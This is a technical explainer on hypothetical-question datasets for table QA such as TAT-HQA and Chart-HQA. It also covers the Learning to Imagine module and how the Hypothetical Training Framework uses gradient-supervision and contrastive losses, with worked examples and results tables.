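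Tenet's false statements do little to stop a model from answering from memory. The training table still agrees with the real facts, so a model that has memorised those facts can tell the true statement from the false one without reading the table. Consistent with this, on about 1,000 statements about tables that contradicted Wikipedia, a model trained on Tenet's examples scored 65% and one trained on human-written examples scored 64%. On tables from outside Wikipedia, the scores were 84% and 77%, but that test had only about 150 statements.

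Language models have made contrasting examples easier to produce, but recent work, including ContraTable, uses these models mainly to write or change sentences. *CRAFT* (2026) generates up to three counterfactual versions of a statement and reasons about each one separately. This made at least one correct attempt somewhat more likely, and it helped more than repeating the original reasoning.

A current model that can run code could easily recalculate the five cells in Li and colleagues' example, so their 2023 comparison of human effort may overstate the effort needed today. Finding every dependent figure and deciding what stays fixed is harder. Models often failed to recognise contradictory data in TrustDABench, which suggests that a model should not be the only check on its own edits. A program could test whether each calculation that held in the original table still holds in the edited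 one. This test would have caught the 15.4%, but it would miss any relationship that was already incorrect in the original table.

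## Hypothetical questions in place of edited tables: the TAT-HQA dataset

Li and colleagues (2023) show how a hypothetical question can replace an edited table. Using the two-year financial table from the opening section, they ask which year would be more profitable "if the revenue in 2019 were $38,298". In the table, profit is higher in 2018 (31,326) than in 2019 (29,748). To answer the hypothetical question, the reader subtracts the 2019 costs from the assumed revenue, which gives a 2019 profit of 38,298 − 4,550 = 33,748 and changes the answer from 2018 to 2019.

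A fully edited table gives the same answer, but the annotator has already entered the 33,748. A model that answers from memorised company results, or always favours 2018, is wrong in both cases.

### How annotators made the dataset

Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Imagine*, introduced TAT-HQA, a dataset of 8,283 hypothetical questions based on TAT-QA. Students of finance-related subjects took an ordinary question, imagined a change to one of the numbers, phrased it as an assumption in their own words and calculated the new answer. The published example uses this table of inventories:

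| Inventories, in thousands of dollars | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and assemblies bought in | 137,566 | 134,298 |
| Work in process | 186,240 | 174,550 |
| Finished goods | 162,935 | 133,682 |
| Total | 486,741 | 442,530 |

The ordinary question asks for the change in finished goods from 2018 to 2019, which is 133,682 − 162,935 = −29,253. The hypothetical question assumes that the 2019 amount was 132,935, which makes the answer −30,000.

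About 84% of the questions require arithmetic like this. Another 947 ask for one or more entries from the table or text, and 377 ask for a count. The published sizes of the training, validation and test sets (6,229, 823 and 831) add up to 400 fewer than the total, perhaps because 6,229 is a misprint for 6,629.

Li and colleagues sorted the assumptions into eight operations. Here *T* is the number in the table and *P* is the number in the assumption. The examples are illustrative, and the counts cover the 6,552 questions with a label:

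| Operation | New value | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | *P* | "if revenue were $38,298" | 5,608 |
| Add | *T* + *P* | "if revenue were $4,000 higher" | 343 |
| Subtract | *T* − *P* | "if revenue were $4,000 lower" | 227 |
| Multiply | *T* × *P* | "if revenue doubled" | 92 |
| Divide | *T* / *P* | "if revenue were a third as large" | 8 |
| Increase by a percentage | *T* × (100 + *P*) / 100 | "if revenue were 10% higher" | 136 |
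| Decrease by a percentage | *T* × (100 − *P*) / 100 | "if revenue were 10% lower" | 68 |
| Replace and update the total | *P*, and total − *T* + *P* | "if finished goods were $132,935", in a question about the total | 70 |

In 86% of these questions, the assumption simply supplies the new number. Only about 1% have a label that also changes a total.

TAGOP, trained only on ordinary questions, had an F1 of 68.6 on TAT-QA and 3.8 on TAT-HQA. This drop is not evidence of a shortcut. The assumptions change the answers, so a model that answered every ordinary question correctly but overlooked the assumptions would also score close to zero. TAGOP had also learned to take its numbers from the table and text, but a hypothetical question itself contains one of the numbers needed. Further training on TAT-HQA raised TAGOP's exact match from 2.8 to 41.1.

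### The Learning to Imagine module

To improve on this, Li and colleagues added a module to TAGOP that applies the assumption before TAGOP answers. For the question about finished goods, it works like this:

1. The language model RoBERTa reads the table, text, question and assumption together.
2. Three additional attention layers connect the assumption with the rest of the input, so that "the amount in 2019" can be matched to the right cell.
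3. The module scores every number. The highest-scoring number in the table or text is the one to change (133,682), and the highest-scoring number in the assumption is the one to use (132,935).
4. A classifier chooses one of the eight operations, in this case "replace".
5. The module puts the result into a copy of the table, and TAGOP calculates the answer from that copy: 132,935 − 162,935 = −30,000.

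The training labels for steps 3 and 4 come from comparing two calculations that the datasets already contain. The original is 133,682 − 162,935 and the hypothetical one is 132,935 − 162,935, so 132,935 must be the new number. During training, the model minimises the sum of its errors in the answer, the choice of numbers and the choice of operation.

With the module, exact match on the test questions rose from 41.1 to 54.4, averaged over five training runs. A different addition to TAGOP, which trains it to distinguish the representations of related questions, reached 45.4. The gain from the module varied by operation:

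| Operation | Test questions | TAGOP | TAGOP with the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 570 | 47.4 | 60.5 |
| Add or subtract | 50 | 2.0 | 29.6 |
| Multiply or divide | 7 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| Change by a percentage | 15 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| Replace and update the total | 12 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

TAGOP probably fails on additions and percentages because it applies only one operator per question. It cannot first raise revenue by 10% and then subtract last year's figure. The module does the first calculation separately.

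However, about three quarters of the gain on these questions comes from replacements, where the reason the module helps is less clear. Li and colleagues also trained a version without the labels for steps 3 and 4, so it learned only from the final answers. This version did worse on most operations but about as well on replacements. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the extra attention layers rather than from explicitly teaching the model which number to change.

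The module chose the right operation for 96.4% of questions and the right number to change for 82.9%. The operation is easy to guess, since always choosing "replace" would be right for 87% of the labelled test questions. Finding the number is harder, and a simple method that looks for shared words succeeded only 52.5% of the time. If both of the module's percentages apply to the whole test set, it got both choices right for at least 79% of questions. Only 54.4% of the final answers were correct, so many errors must arise later, when the system picks the new number or calculates the answer.

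After training on hypothetical questions, the model with the module did worse than the original TAGOP on ordinary questions that ask for entries or counts, though about equally well on arithmetic. Li and colleagues suggest that the training answers conflict, because adding a hypothetical assumption changes the answer while the table and underlying question stay the same.

### When a hypothetical question is equivalent to an edited table

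A hypothetical question is equivalent to an edited table if its assumption determines every figure that the answer depends on. Often it does so only if the reader also makes an unstated assumption about what stays the same. Suppose the 2019 revenue were $36,000. If costs stay at $4,550, the profit is $31,450 and 2019 is the more profitable year. If costs stay at the same share of revenue, about 13.3%, they rise to $4,776, the profit is $31,224, and 2018 is the more profitable year.

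An annotator who edits a table has to make the same choice, but it is visible in the finished table. With a hypothetical question, the model has to guess which convention the annotator used. Annotators can reduce this problem by choosing numbers well away from the point where the answer changes. At $38,298, for example, both conventions give 2019.

Some assumptions contradict the structure of the data. *Chart-HQA* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doubling one slice of a pie chart, which would push the total above 100%. A table that breaks revenue down by percentage has the same problem. If one share grows, others must shrink, but the assumption does not specify which.

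The hypothetical question requires more steps than the edited table, even when both have the same right answer. With the edited table, a model only has to find two profits and compare them, while the hypothetical question also requires it to notice that the 29,748 in the table no longer applies, find the 2019 costs and calculate a new profit. A wrong answer can come from a shortcut or from a mistake in any of these steps, so hypothetical questions are a less precise test for shortcuts than edited tables. They may still be useful for training.

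The Learning to Imagine module largely skips these extra steps. Except in the rare operation that updates a total, it changes only one number. In the inventory example, the total for 2019 should fall from 442,530 to 441,783, but the copy keeps the old figure. This does not affect the answer, because the question is not about the total. In the net-profit example, the module would change the revenue to 38,298 and leave the profit at 29,748. Comparing the two profits in that copy gives 2018, the wrong answer. Annotators produce the same kind of inconsistent table when they edit one cell and ignore the rest.

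Li and colleagues propose applying the module repeatedly, but leave this for future work. The module would first calculate the 2019 profit from the new revenue, then put that figure into the table, and then compare the years.

*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) describes what-if analysis as changing the inputs to a model, such as the formulas in a spreadsheet, and observing the outcomes. TAT-HQA's printed tables have no formulas, so a system has to infer how the numbers are related from their values and the row labels.

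### How a single hypothetical question creates a new shortcut

TAT-HQA has at most one hypothetical question for each original question, and the assumption in it changes the answer. Li and colleagues (2023) point out that the entry named in the assumption usually either becomes the new answer or stops being the answer. A model can exploit this pattern without doing the calculation.

One possible rule is to answer with the year that the assumption names. Another is to work out the answer to the ordinary question and then switch to the other year. These are the results for three assumptions about the financial table, where the original answer is 2018:

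| Assumed revenue | Profit in 2019 | Profit in 2018 | Right answer | Answer with the named year | Switch to the other year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $38,298 in 2019 | 33,748 | 31,326 | 2019 | 2019 | 2019 |
| $30,000 in 2018 | 29,748 | 23,760 | 2019 | 2018 | 2019 |
| $30,000 in 2019 | 25,450 | 31,326 | 2018 | 2019 | 2019 |

The rule of naming the year in the assumption works when the assumption raises the losing year's figure but fails when it lowers the winning year's figure. When there are only two years to choose from, the switching rule works for every assumption that changes the answer. It fails only on the third assumption, which keeps the original answer. TAT-HQA lacks such questions, so training on it gives a model no reason to check whether the assumed number changes the answer. Adding a second hypothetical question that keeps the original answer gives the model a reason to check.

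Neither paper measures how often a model trained on TAT-HQA follows these rules. The rules are less useful for the dataset's arithmetic questions, where the model has to calculate a new number.

### Results for newer models

The public leaderboard for *TAT-HQA* has had no new entry since December 2023, when RSTQA reached an exact match of 57.6. The leaderboard lists human performance as an exact match of 84.1 and an F1 of 90.8. Both figures are the same as those for TAT-QA, so they probably come from the older dataset and do not measure how well people answer hypothetical questions.

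Current models would probably score far above 57.6 on TAT-HQA, because most of its questions require only one substitution and a short calculation, but the leaderboard has no result to confirm this. On ordinary questions from a filtered part of TAT-QA, *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text* (2026) reports an exact match of 82.67 for TAT-LLM, a language model fine-tuned for this kind of question, and a higher score for its own method.

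The closest newer test uses charts instead of tables. Chen and colleagues built Chart-HQA by adding assumptions to questions from ChartQA, an existing benchmark. GPT-4 wrote the new questions, and seven experts checked them and kept 63.4%, leaving about 2,170. Numerical answers count as correct if they are within 5% of the right value. These are the accuracies of some of the 18 models, in percent:

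| Model | Ordinary questions | Hypothetical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 89.5 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 87.3 | 57.2 |
| DePlot with GPT-3.5 | 76.7 | 49.5 |
| ChartLlama | 69.7 | 17.2 |

The two versions of Qwen2.5-VL differ by 2 points on ordinary questions but by 9 on hypothetical ones. ChartLlama, a model trained specifically for charts, lost three quarters of its score. Chen and colleagues take the losses as a sign that models rely on memory instead of reading the chart. But the hypothetical questions also require more calculation, and not every ordinary question has a hypothetical version, so the losses do not measure reliance on memory. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

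One example from the paper resembles the switching rule. The assumption changes a value in the chart but leaves the right answer at 51%. Four models answered the ordinary question correctly. When the assumption was added, GPT-4o still answered correctly, but Gemini 2.0, Qwen-VL-Max and InternVL2.5-78B changed their answers. This is a single case, and Chart-HQA probably contains few others like it, because GPT-4 was instructed to write questions whose answers differ from the original.

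More recent evidence suggests that models still have difficulty carrying a change through dependent cells. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests models on business spreadsheets. On its financial modelling tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.69% for modifying cells but only 34.00% for overall accuracy. *SpreadsheetBench 2* attributes the gap to the difficulty of keeping interdependent cells consistent over many steps. These tasks are much longer than a question about one assumption, so the 34% does not estimate how often the model would answer such a question correctly.

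A program can check the answers in all these tests, but it often can't check answers to "what if" questions about the world. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests six models on 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Many answers are defensible, so another language model grades the reasoning. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 out of 100, but this score measures the quality of its explanations, not whether it can apply an assumption to a table.

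## How training on paired hypothetical questions works

The Hypothetical Training Framework (HTF), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, counters the switching rule by pairing each assumption that changes the answer with one that keeps it. HTF also changes the training objective so that the model learns from the difference between the two hypothetical questions as well as from the right answer to each question.

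### Three questions about one table

HTF trains on groups of three questions about the same unedited table. Here is a group for the financial table from the opening section:

| Question | Wording | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | In which year was the net profit larger? | 2018 |
| Same-answer | The same, if the revenue in 2019 were $30,000 | 2018 |
| Changed-answer | The same, if the revenue in 2019 were $38,298 | 2019 |

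The 2018 profit is 31,326 and the 2019 costs are 4,550, so 2019 becomes the more profitable year only if its revenue exceeds 35,876. Both assumptions are about the same cell, so the two answers differ only because the assumed numbers differ.

### How TAGOP scores possible answers

Li and colleagues built HTF on TAGOP. In Zhu and colleagues' design, TAGOP passes the question, the linearised table and the paragraphs to RoBERTa as one sequence. RoBERTa turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The vectors form a grid X with one row per token.

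A small two-layer network then scores each row of X separately for how likely that row's token is to be part of the answer. TAGOP selects a table cell if it labels any of the cell's tokens as part of the answer. Another classifier decides whether to return one item, return several or count them.

Li and colleagues left out questions that explicitly require arithmetic. Questions that compare profits remain, because their answer is a heading in the table.

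TAGOP's ordinary loss, L_t, is the sum of its errors on the token labels and the answer type. Each error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right choice, so a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

### The two added losses

HTF adds two losses based on the gradient of an answer's score with respect to X. This gradient measures how quickly the score changes as each number in X increases, so it points in the direction that raises the score fastest. Ordinary training also uses gradients, but with respect to the model's weights.

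The formulas use these symbols:

- X_orig, X_same and X_changed are the grids for the original, same-answer and changed-answer questions.
- s_old and s_new are the scores, before their conversion to probabilities, of the original answer (2018) and the changed answer (2019).
- ∇s_new(X_orig) is the gradient of s_new, calculated at X_orig.
- cos(u, v) is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, or u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each grid counts as one long vector.
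- α and β are weights that set how much the added losses matter.

The losses are:

L_f = 1 − cos(∇s_new(X_orig), X_changed − X_same)

L_h = 1 − cos(∇s_old(X_changed), X_same − X_changed)

total loss = L_t + αL_f + βL_h

Replacing $30,000 with $38,298 moves the representation from X_same to X_changed. L_f is low if moving in that direction raises the score of 2019, and L_h is low if moving in the opposite direction raises the score of 2018. Both range from 0 to 2.

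For each group of three questions, a program would take these steps:

1. Run RoBERTa on the table with each question to get X_orig, X_same and X_changed.
2. Calculate L_t from the model's answers.
3. Subtract X_same from X_changed.
4. At X_orig, calculate the gradient of the changed answer's score, and compare it with the difference from step 3 to get L_f.
5. At X_changed, calculate the gradient of the original answer's score, and compare it with the same difference, reversed, to get L_h.
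6. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the total loss.

If an answer has several tokens, the program can add up their scores before calculating the gradient. Step 6 requires second-order derivatives because L_f and L_h already contain gradients. In PyTorch, the `create_graph` option keeps the information needed to calculate these derivatives.

### Deriving the losses

The derivation adapts an argument that Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, made for pairs of edited examples. A model that uses the assumed number should give 2019 a higher score on the changed-answer question than on the same-answer question. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in a function over a short step as the gradient multiplied by the step:

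s_new(X_changed) − s_new(X_same) ≈ ∇s_new(X_same) · (X_changed − X_same)

Training can therefore widen the gap between the two scores by increasing the dot product on the right. The dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together and by the cosine of the angle between them. Li and colleagues use only the cosine, for a reason the example below illustrates. They also replace X_same with X_orig in the gradient, which gives L_f.

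Exchanging the roles of the two hypothetical questions gives L_h, without any replacement:

s_old(X_same) − s_old(X_changed) ≈ ∇s_old(X_changed) · (X_same − X_changed)

Both losses rely on X_same and X_changed being close enough that the higher-order terms of the expansion are negligible. This is plausible because the questions differ in only one number. However, the representations must also differ enough to produce different answers, and Li and colleagues do not report how far apart they are.

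L_f also assumes that the gradient at the original question can replace the gradient at the same-answer question. Li and colleagues argue that the two questions share a table, a basic meaning and an answer, so the same change should lead to the new answer. But the original question contains no hypothetical assumption, and a network's gradient can vary from one point to another. In practice the replacement did no harm, since a version that used the same-answer question's gradient, as the expansion suggests, scored slightly lower than L_f.

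### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a representation had only two numbers. One encodes how far left the 2019 column stands, and the other encodes the size of the 2019 profit under the assumption. The two hypothetical questions use the same table, so only the profit differs:

X_same = (1, 0.2) and X_changed = (1, 0.7), so X_changed − X_same = (0, 0.5)

The table compares four possible gradients of the score for 2019:

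| Gradient | What the score depends on | Dot product with (0, 0.5) | Cosine | L_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Profit only | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | Position more than profit | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| (8, 6) | The same mixture, ten times as strongly | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0) | Position only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient (0, 1) is aligned with the difference between the two questions, so L_f is 0. The gradient (0.8, 0.6) is misaligned because the score also depends on position, which is the same for both questions. To reduce L_f, training has to make the score depend less on position relative to profit.

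The gradient (8, 6) points in the same direction as (0.8, 0.6) but is ten times as long. Its dot product is 3, six times that of the aligned gradient, although the model relies on position as much as before. Training to maximise the dot product could therefore succeed by lengthening the gradient without changing its direction. The cosine stays at 0.6, so lengthening the gradient does not reduce L_f.

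### Applying the losses to a whole table

The TAGOP code that Zhu and colleagues released uses RoBERTa-large, which represents each token with 1,024 numbers. A 400-token input is therefore represented by about 410,000 numbers, most of which have no simple meaning like "profit" or "position".

TAGOP's design also limits how well the vectors can align. A token's score depends only on that token's row of X, so the gradient of the score for 2019 is zero in every row except those for the answer "2019". But X_changed and X_same can differ in every row, because RoBERTa makes each token's row depend on the other tokens, including the assumed number. If all 400 rows changed equally and the answer took up one row, the highest possible cosine would be 1/√400 = 0.05, and L_f could not fall below 0.95.

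To reduce L_f further, RoBERTa would have to concentrate the change in the row for "2019". This could be useful, because the scoring network needs the effect of the assumption to appear in that row. This reasoning is an inference from the formulas, and Li and colleagues do not discuss it.

The rows of the three grids also need to line up. If the question comes before the table, adding an assumption to it pushes every table token further down, and the program would compare the row for "2019" with the row for a different token. Putting the table first avoids this. Li and colleagues did this in their 2022 model, and the notation in the 2023 paper suggests the same order, though the paper does not explain how it aligns the grids.

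The losses work less well for questions with several answers. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, net sales in America exceed $200,000 in both 2018 and 2017. If the 2017 sales were $150,000, the changed answer would be 2018 alone. L_f would train the model to raise the score of 2018 as the 2017 sales fall, although 2018 is right in both cases. L_h is more useful here because the original answer includes 2017, whose score should change.

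### Making the same-answer questions

TAT-HQA supplies the changed-answer questions. A field named `rel_question` in its data files links each of them to the original question, as the documentation for *TAT-HQA* explains. Li and colleagues generated the same-answer questions with a rule:

1. Find comparison questions by looking for "larger", "higher", "highest", "largest", "exceed" or "less than".
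2. Extract the table entry and the new number from the assumption.
3. If the assumption makes that entry the answer, divide the number by a random factor between 5 and 10. If the assumption stops that entry from being the answer, multiply the number by such a factor instead.

This produced 709 questions, increasing the training set from 8,772 to 9,481. Li and colleagues added none of them to the 1,055 validation questions, which they used to choose settings and the final version of each model. A model that always switches its answer when a question contains an assumption would therefore not lose points for doing so on the validation set.

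For the assumption "if the revenue in 2019 were $38,298", the rule gives a number between about $3,830 and $7,660. The 2019 result is then between a loss of $720 and a profit of $3,110, so the answer remains 2018. The large factor makes this outcome likely, so the program doesn't need to calculate the tipping point of $35,876.

Such extreme numbers could become a new cue. The $30,000 in Li and colleagues' illustration is about 13% below the actual revenue, while the rule's numbers are 78% to 89% below it. If the annotators who wrote the changed-answer questions mostly chose realistic numbers, a model could learn to keep the original answer when the assumed number is far from the table's values and to change it otherwise. It would then get the $30,000 question wrong. This is an inference that Li and colleagues did not test. Testing a model on same-answer questions with moderate numbers would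 show whether it relies on this cue.

The rule can also produce wrong labels. In an earlier example, raising the 2018 costs to $16,240 changes the answer from 2018 to 2019. Because 2018 was the original answer, applying the rule literally means multiplying the costs by at least 5 and labeling the answer 2018. But higher costs reduce the 2018 profit further, so the right answer is still 2019. The rule works only when a larger number makes its year more likely to be the answer. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 709 questions have this problem.

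### Training in two stages

Li and colleagues first trained the model with only the ordinary loss, because its gradients are unstable early in training and do not yet reflect what would change an answer. They then added L_f and L_h:

| Setting | Initial training | Training with the added losses |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All 9,481 questions | Groups of three questions |
| Loss | L_t | L_t + 0.01 L_f + 0.01 L_h |
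| Epochs (passes through the data) | 80 | 60 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Batch size | 16 | 16 |

Each group needs one of the 709 generated questions, so there can be at most 709 groups. These would contain 2,127 questions, or 22% of the training set. The added losses therefore act directly on only a small part of the data, all of it comparison questions.

Li and colleagues tried loss weights of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, and chose the smallest. They did not try lower values, so the best weight could be below 0.01. At this weight, each added loss contributes at most 0.02 to the total. Even that small amount can matter after the initial training, when L_t is already low for many questions.

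In the second stage, Li and colleagues began checking the model on the validation questions after 10 epochs and kept the version with the highest exact match score. Training took about 15 hours on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

Li and colleagues otherwise kept TAGOP's released settings, including the Adam optimiser. The released code uses a learning rate of 0.000015 for RoBERTa and 0.0005 for the layers added to it. The HTF paper gives only one rate per stage, so anyone reproducing the method has to decide which layers it applies to. A rate of 0.0001 would be high for RoBERTa, so it probably applies to the added layers.

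### Gradient supervision

L_f and L_h are variants of gradient supervision, which Teney and colleagues developed for examples that people or programs had edited to change the answer. If x₁ is the representation of the original example and x₂ that of the edited copy, the added loss is:

L_GS = 1 − cos(∇s(x₁), x₂ − x₁)

Teney and colleagues tested gradient supervision on the film reviews that workers had rewritten for Kaushik and colleagues. They trained a simple model on about 3,400 reviews. Compared with only adding the rewritten reviews to the training data, gradient supervision raised accuracy from 88.7% to 91.2% on rewritten test reviews and from 82.0% to 83.8% on original ones. When they paired the training reviews at random, accuracy fell to 52.0% on rewritten reviews and 49.2% on original ones, about the level of guessing. The benefit therefore came from matching each review with its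 own rewritten version.

With more than two possible answers, Teney and colleagues use the score of the original example's right answer as s. Read literally, this has the wrong sign. Moving from the original question to the changed-answer question should lower the score of 2018, but aligning the gradient of that score with the move would raise it. The Taylor expansion in their paper also reverses the difference, using x₁ − x₂ instead of x₂ − x₁. HTF avoids the sign problem by using the score of the changed answer. Li and colleagues got slightly worse results when they used the original answer's score in HTF instead.

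The methods also compare different questions. To test gradient supervision on tables, Li and colleagues paired each original question with its changed-answer question. The two questions' representations differ because of the new number, but also because only one question contains an assumption. HTF instead compares two questions that both contain an assumption.

To see why this matters, add a third number to the earlier example, which is 1 if the question contains an assumption and 0 otherwise. If X_orig is (1, 0.45, 0), the comparisons are:

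| Comparison | Difference | Cosine if the score depends only on profit | Cosine if it depends only on whether there is an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient supervision: changed-answer minus original | (0, 0.25, 1) | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| HTF: changed-answer minus same-answer | (0, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0 |

In this example, gradient supervision would favour a model that raises the score of 2019 whenever it finds an assumption, even if the method used the changed answer's score. HTF would favour a model that uses the profit. The numbers are invented, and in real training the ordinary loss on same-answer questions would also discourage the model from switching to 2019 whenever it finds an assumption.

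### Contrastive training

Contrastive training compares the representations themselves and does not use the gradients of answer scores. Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Contrast the Counterfactual Samples for Robust Visual Question Answering*, applied it to questions about pictures, such as whether a man is holding a cat. For each picture, a program made one copy with only the parts that matter most for the answer and another with those parts hidden. Training pulls the representation of the original picture towards that of the first copy and pushes it away from that of the second:

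L_c = −log(e^s(a,p) / (e^s(a,p) + e^s(a,n)))

Here *a* is the representation of the original (the anchor), *p* is the representation the anchor should resemble (the positive), *n* is the one it should not resemble (the negative), and *s* is the cosine similarity between two representations. If both cosines are 0.9, the loss is 0.69. If the cosine with the negative falls to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.51.

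Li and colleagues adapted this method to the three table questions. In their description, training pulls the same-answer question closer to the original and pushes it away from the changed-answer question, so the same-answer question is the anchor. Their formula, however, puts the original and changed-answer questions in the numerator and omits the −log. Anyone implementing the method should follow Li and colleagues' description but use Liang and colleagues' formula.

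Before calculating the cosines, Li and colleagues reduced each grid to a single vector by taking the highest value in each column. The rows therefore do not need to line up, and the calculation requires no second-order derivatives. They gave the contrastive loss a weight of 0.1.

In their earlier study of TAT-HQA (2022), Li and colleagues instead used each hypothetical question's original as the positive example and a randomly chosen original as the negative. This trains the model to represent a hypothetical question and its original similarly even though their answers differ, so the model learns which questions are related but not which assumptions change the answer.

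Liang and colleagues compared contrastive training with gradient supervision on two picture datasets. In VQA-CP v2, the common answers differ between the training and test questions, which penalises models that rely on frequent answers. VQA v2 has no such deliberate difference. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Training method | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered examples as ordinary training data | 57.74 | 55.50 |
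| With gradient supervision | 57.37 | 45.11 |
| With contrastive training | 59.18 | 57.29 |

Gradient supervision's drop in accuracy on VQA v2 came mostly from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy fell from 61.84% to 36.17%. Liang and colleagues used their own implementation of gradient supervision and reported results for a single random seed. Teney and colleagues had found that the method gave a small gain on VQA-CP v2, from 46.0% to 46.8%, using a different base model and different altered pictures. Liang and colleagues' comparison favours contrastive training for pictures, but it does not show that gradient supervision generally harms a model.

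On tables, contrastive training can push the two hypothetical questions apart in directions that don't affect the answer scores. In the two-dimensional example, a model could reduce the contrastive loss by adding a third number that differs between the questions but that the scoring network ignores. Its answers would stay the same, and only the ordinary loss would push it to use the difference. HTF addresses this with L_f and L_h, which connect the difference directly to the scores of 2019 and 2018.

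## What training on paired hypothetical questions achieved

HTF made TAGOP more accurate on edited tables, but most of the improvement came from the added questions and a smaller part from the gradient losses. On a test of 921 edited tables, TAGOP's exact match was 32.2 after training on ordinary questions only. It rose to 37.2 when Li and colleagues just added both kinds of hypothetical question to the training data, and to 39.7 with the full framework, which still failed on about six in ten of the edited tables.

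### The three tests

The first test is the validation set, which has 1,055 ordinary and hypothetical questions from TAT-QA and TAT-HQA. About one in eight is probably hypothetical, judging by the sizes of the two datasets. Li and colleagues also used this set to choose settings and the final version of each model, so scores on it are likely somewhat too high.

The second is the stress test, which Li and colleagues made by hand. They replaced the original number in the table with the one assumed in the hypothetical question, so the ordinary question has the same answer as the hypothetical one. In one example, net sales in America were $259,105 in 2018 and $274,056 in 2017, so the answer to "In which year was the net sale in America larger?" is 2017. The edited table gives $150,000 for 2017, which changes the answer to 2018. At least 606 of the 921 questions ask which values are above or below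 a threshold.

Li and colleagues changed no other cells, so some tables are inconsistent, and a model that reads such a table correctly can lose points. But students who checked a sample judged 91% of its tables consistent. Even if that figure is rough, inconsistencies are unlikely to explain why TAGOP got two thirds of the questions wrong.

The third test uses MultiHiertt, another dataset of questions about tables and text in financial reports. Its documents are long and contain several tables with layered headings, so a separate program first retrieves the relevant parts. Li and colleagues made three versions of this test, using the top five or six results from the tables and the top five or ten from the text. They dropped questions whose answer was not among the retrieved parts, which left 418 questions in total. None of the models had been trained on MultiHiertt, so the test measures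 how well the training transfers to a new dataset.

### Results

Li and colleagues compared HTF with eight other ways of training TAGOP. Three of them differ only in the training data. Contrastive training and gradient supervision also use the relationship between questions, as the previous section explained. The remaining three methods try to remove biases:

- **CF-VQA** trains an additional branch that sees the table and text but not the question. Nobody can properly answer an unknown question, so whatever this branch predicts is bias, and the method subtracts it at test time. Ko and colleagues' position-only predictor works on a similar principle.
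- **xERM** extends CF-VQA by weighting the two branches according to their errors.
- **BAI** sorts the training examples into groups that seem to have different biases, then trains the model to rely on patterns that hold in every group.

| Training method | EM: validation | EM: stress test | EM: MultiHiertt | F1: validation | F1: stress test | F1: MultiHiertt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 62.6 | 32.2 | 9.7 | 74.9 | 40.0 | 12.8 |
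| Changed-answer questions added | 66.5 | 35.4 | 11.5 | 78.9 | 42.0 | 13.7 |
| Both hypothetical questions added | 67.5 | 37.2 | 12.8 | 79.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 |
| CF-VQA | 66.4 | 36.4 | 10.1 | 77.8 | 42.9 | 13.3 |
| xERM | 67.1 | 35.8 | 11.8 | 78.1 | 43.0 | 13.6 |
| BAI | 67.8 | 36.2 | 12.0 | 78.8 | 43.5 | 14.8 |
| Contrastive training | 67.0 | 37.8 | 12.5 | 78.1 | 43.7 | 15.4 |
| Gradient supervision | 66.9 | 36.5 | 11.6 | 78.0 | 43.7 | 14.2 |
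| HTF | 67.9 | 39.7 | 15.3 | 79.2 | 46.0 | 18.5 |

HTF scored highest on every measure. On the stress test, its exact match was 7.5 points higher than with ordinary training. Adding the changed-answer questions contributed 3.2 of these points, adding the same-answer questions another 1.8, and switching to HTF the remaining 2.5, so two thirds of the gain came from the data. The F1 gain was split more evenly, with 3.4 points from the data and 2.6 from HTF.

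The other five methods did little better than adding both hypothetical questions, and often did worse. Only contrastive training had a higher exact match on the stress test (37.8), and none had a higher one on MultiHiertt. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by just adding the paired questions, without implementing second-order derivatives.

The validation scores are less informative because the set includes hypothetical questions, and a model trained without them will probably fail on many. TAGOP scored 4.9 points lower with ordinary training than with training on both hypothetical questions, but about 52 more correct answers among the roughly 130 hypothetical questions would account for the whole difference. The scores therefore do not show whether the added questions made TAGOP better at ordinary ones.

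### How reliable the differences are

Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, error bars or significance tests for these results. In their earlier paper, they averaged five runs on TAT-HQA and reported a spread of 0.7 to 1.1 points in exact match for three versions of TAGOP, which gives an idea of how much its scores vary.

If single runs in the later experiments also vary by about 1 point, the difference between two runs varies by about 1.4 points (1 × √2). The full gain of 7.5 points is much larger than that. The 2.5-point difference between HTF and simply adding the questions, which amounts to about 23 of the 921 questions, is less certain.

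The MultiHiertt result rests on even fewer answers. The reported percentages fit about 140 questions in each version of the test, which gives these approximate numbers of correct answers:

| Retrieved results (tables, text) | Ordinary questions only | Both hypothetical questions added | HTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 14 (10.0%) | 19 (13.6%) | 22 (15.7%) |
| 5, 10 | 12 (8.5%) | 17 (12.1%) | 21 (14.9%) |
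| 6, 10 | 15 (10.5%) | 18 (12.6%) | 22 (15.4%) |

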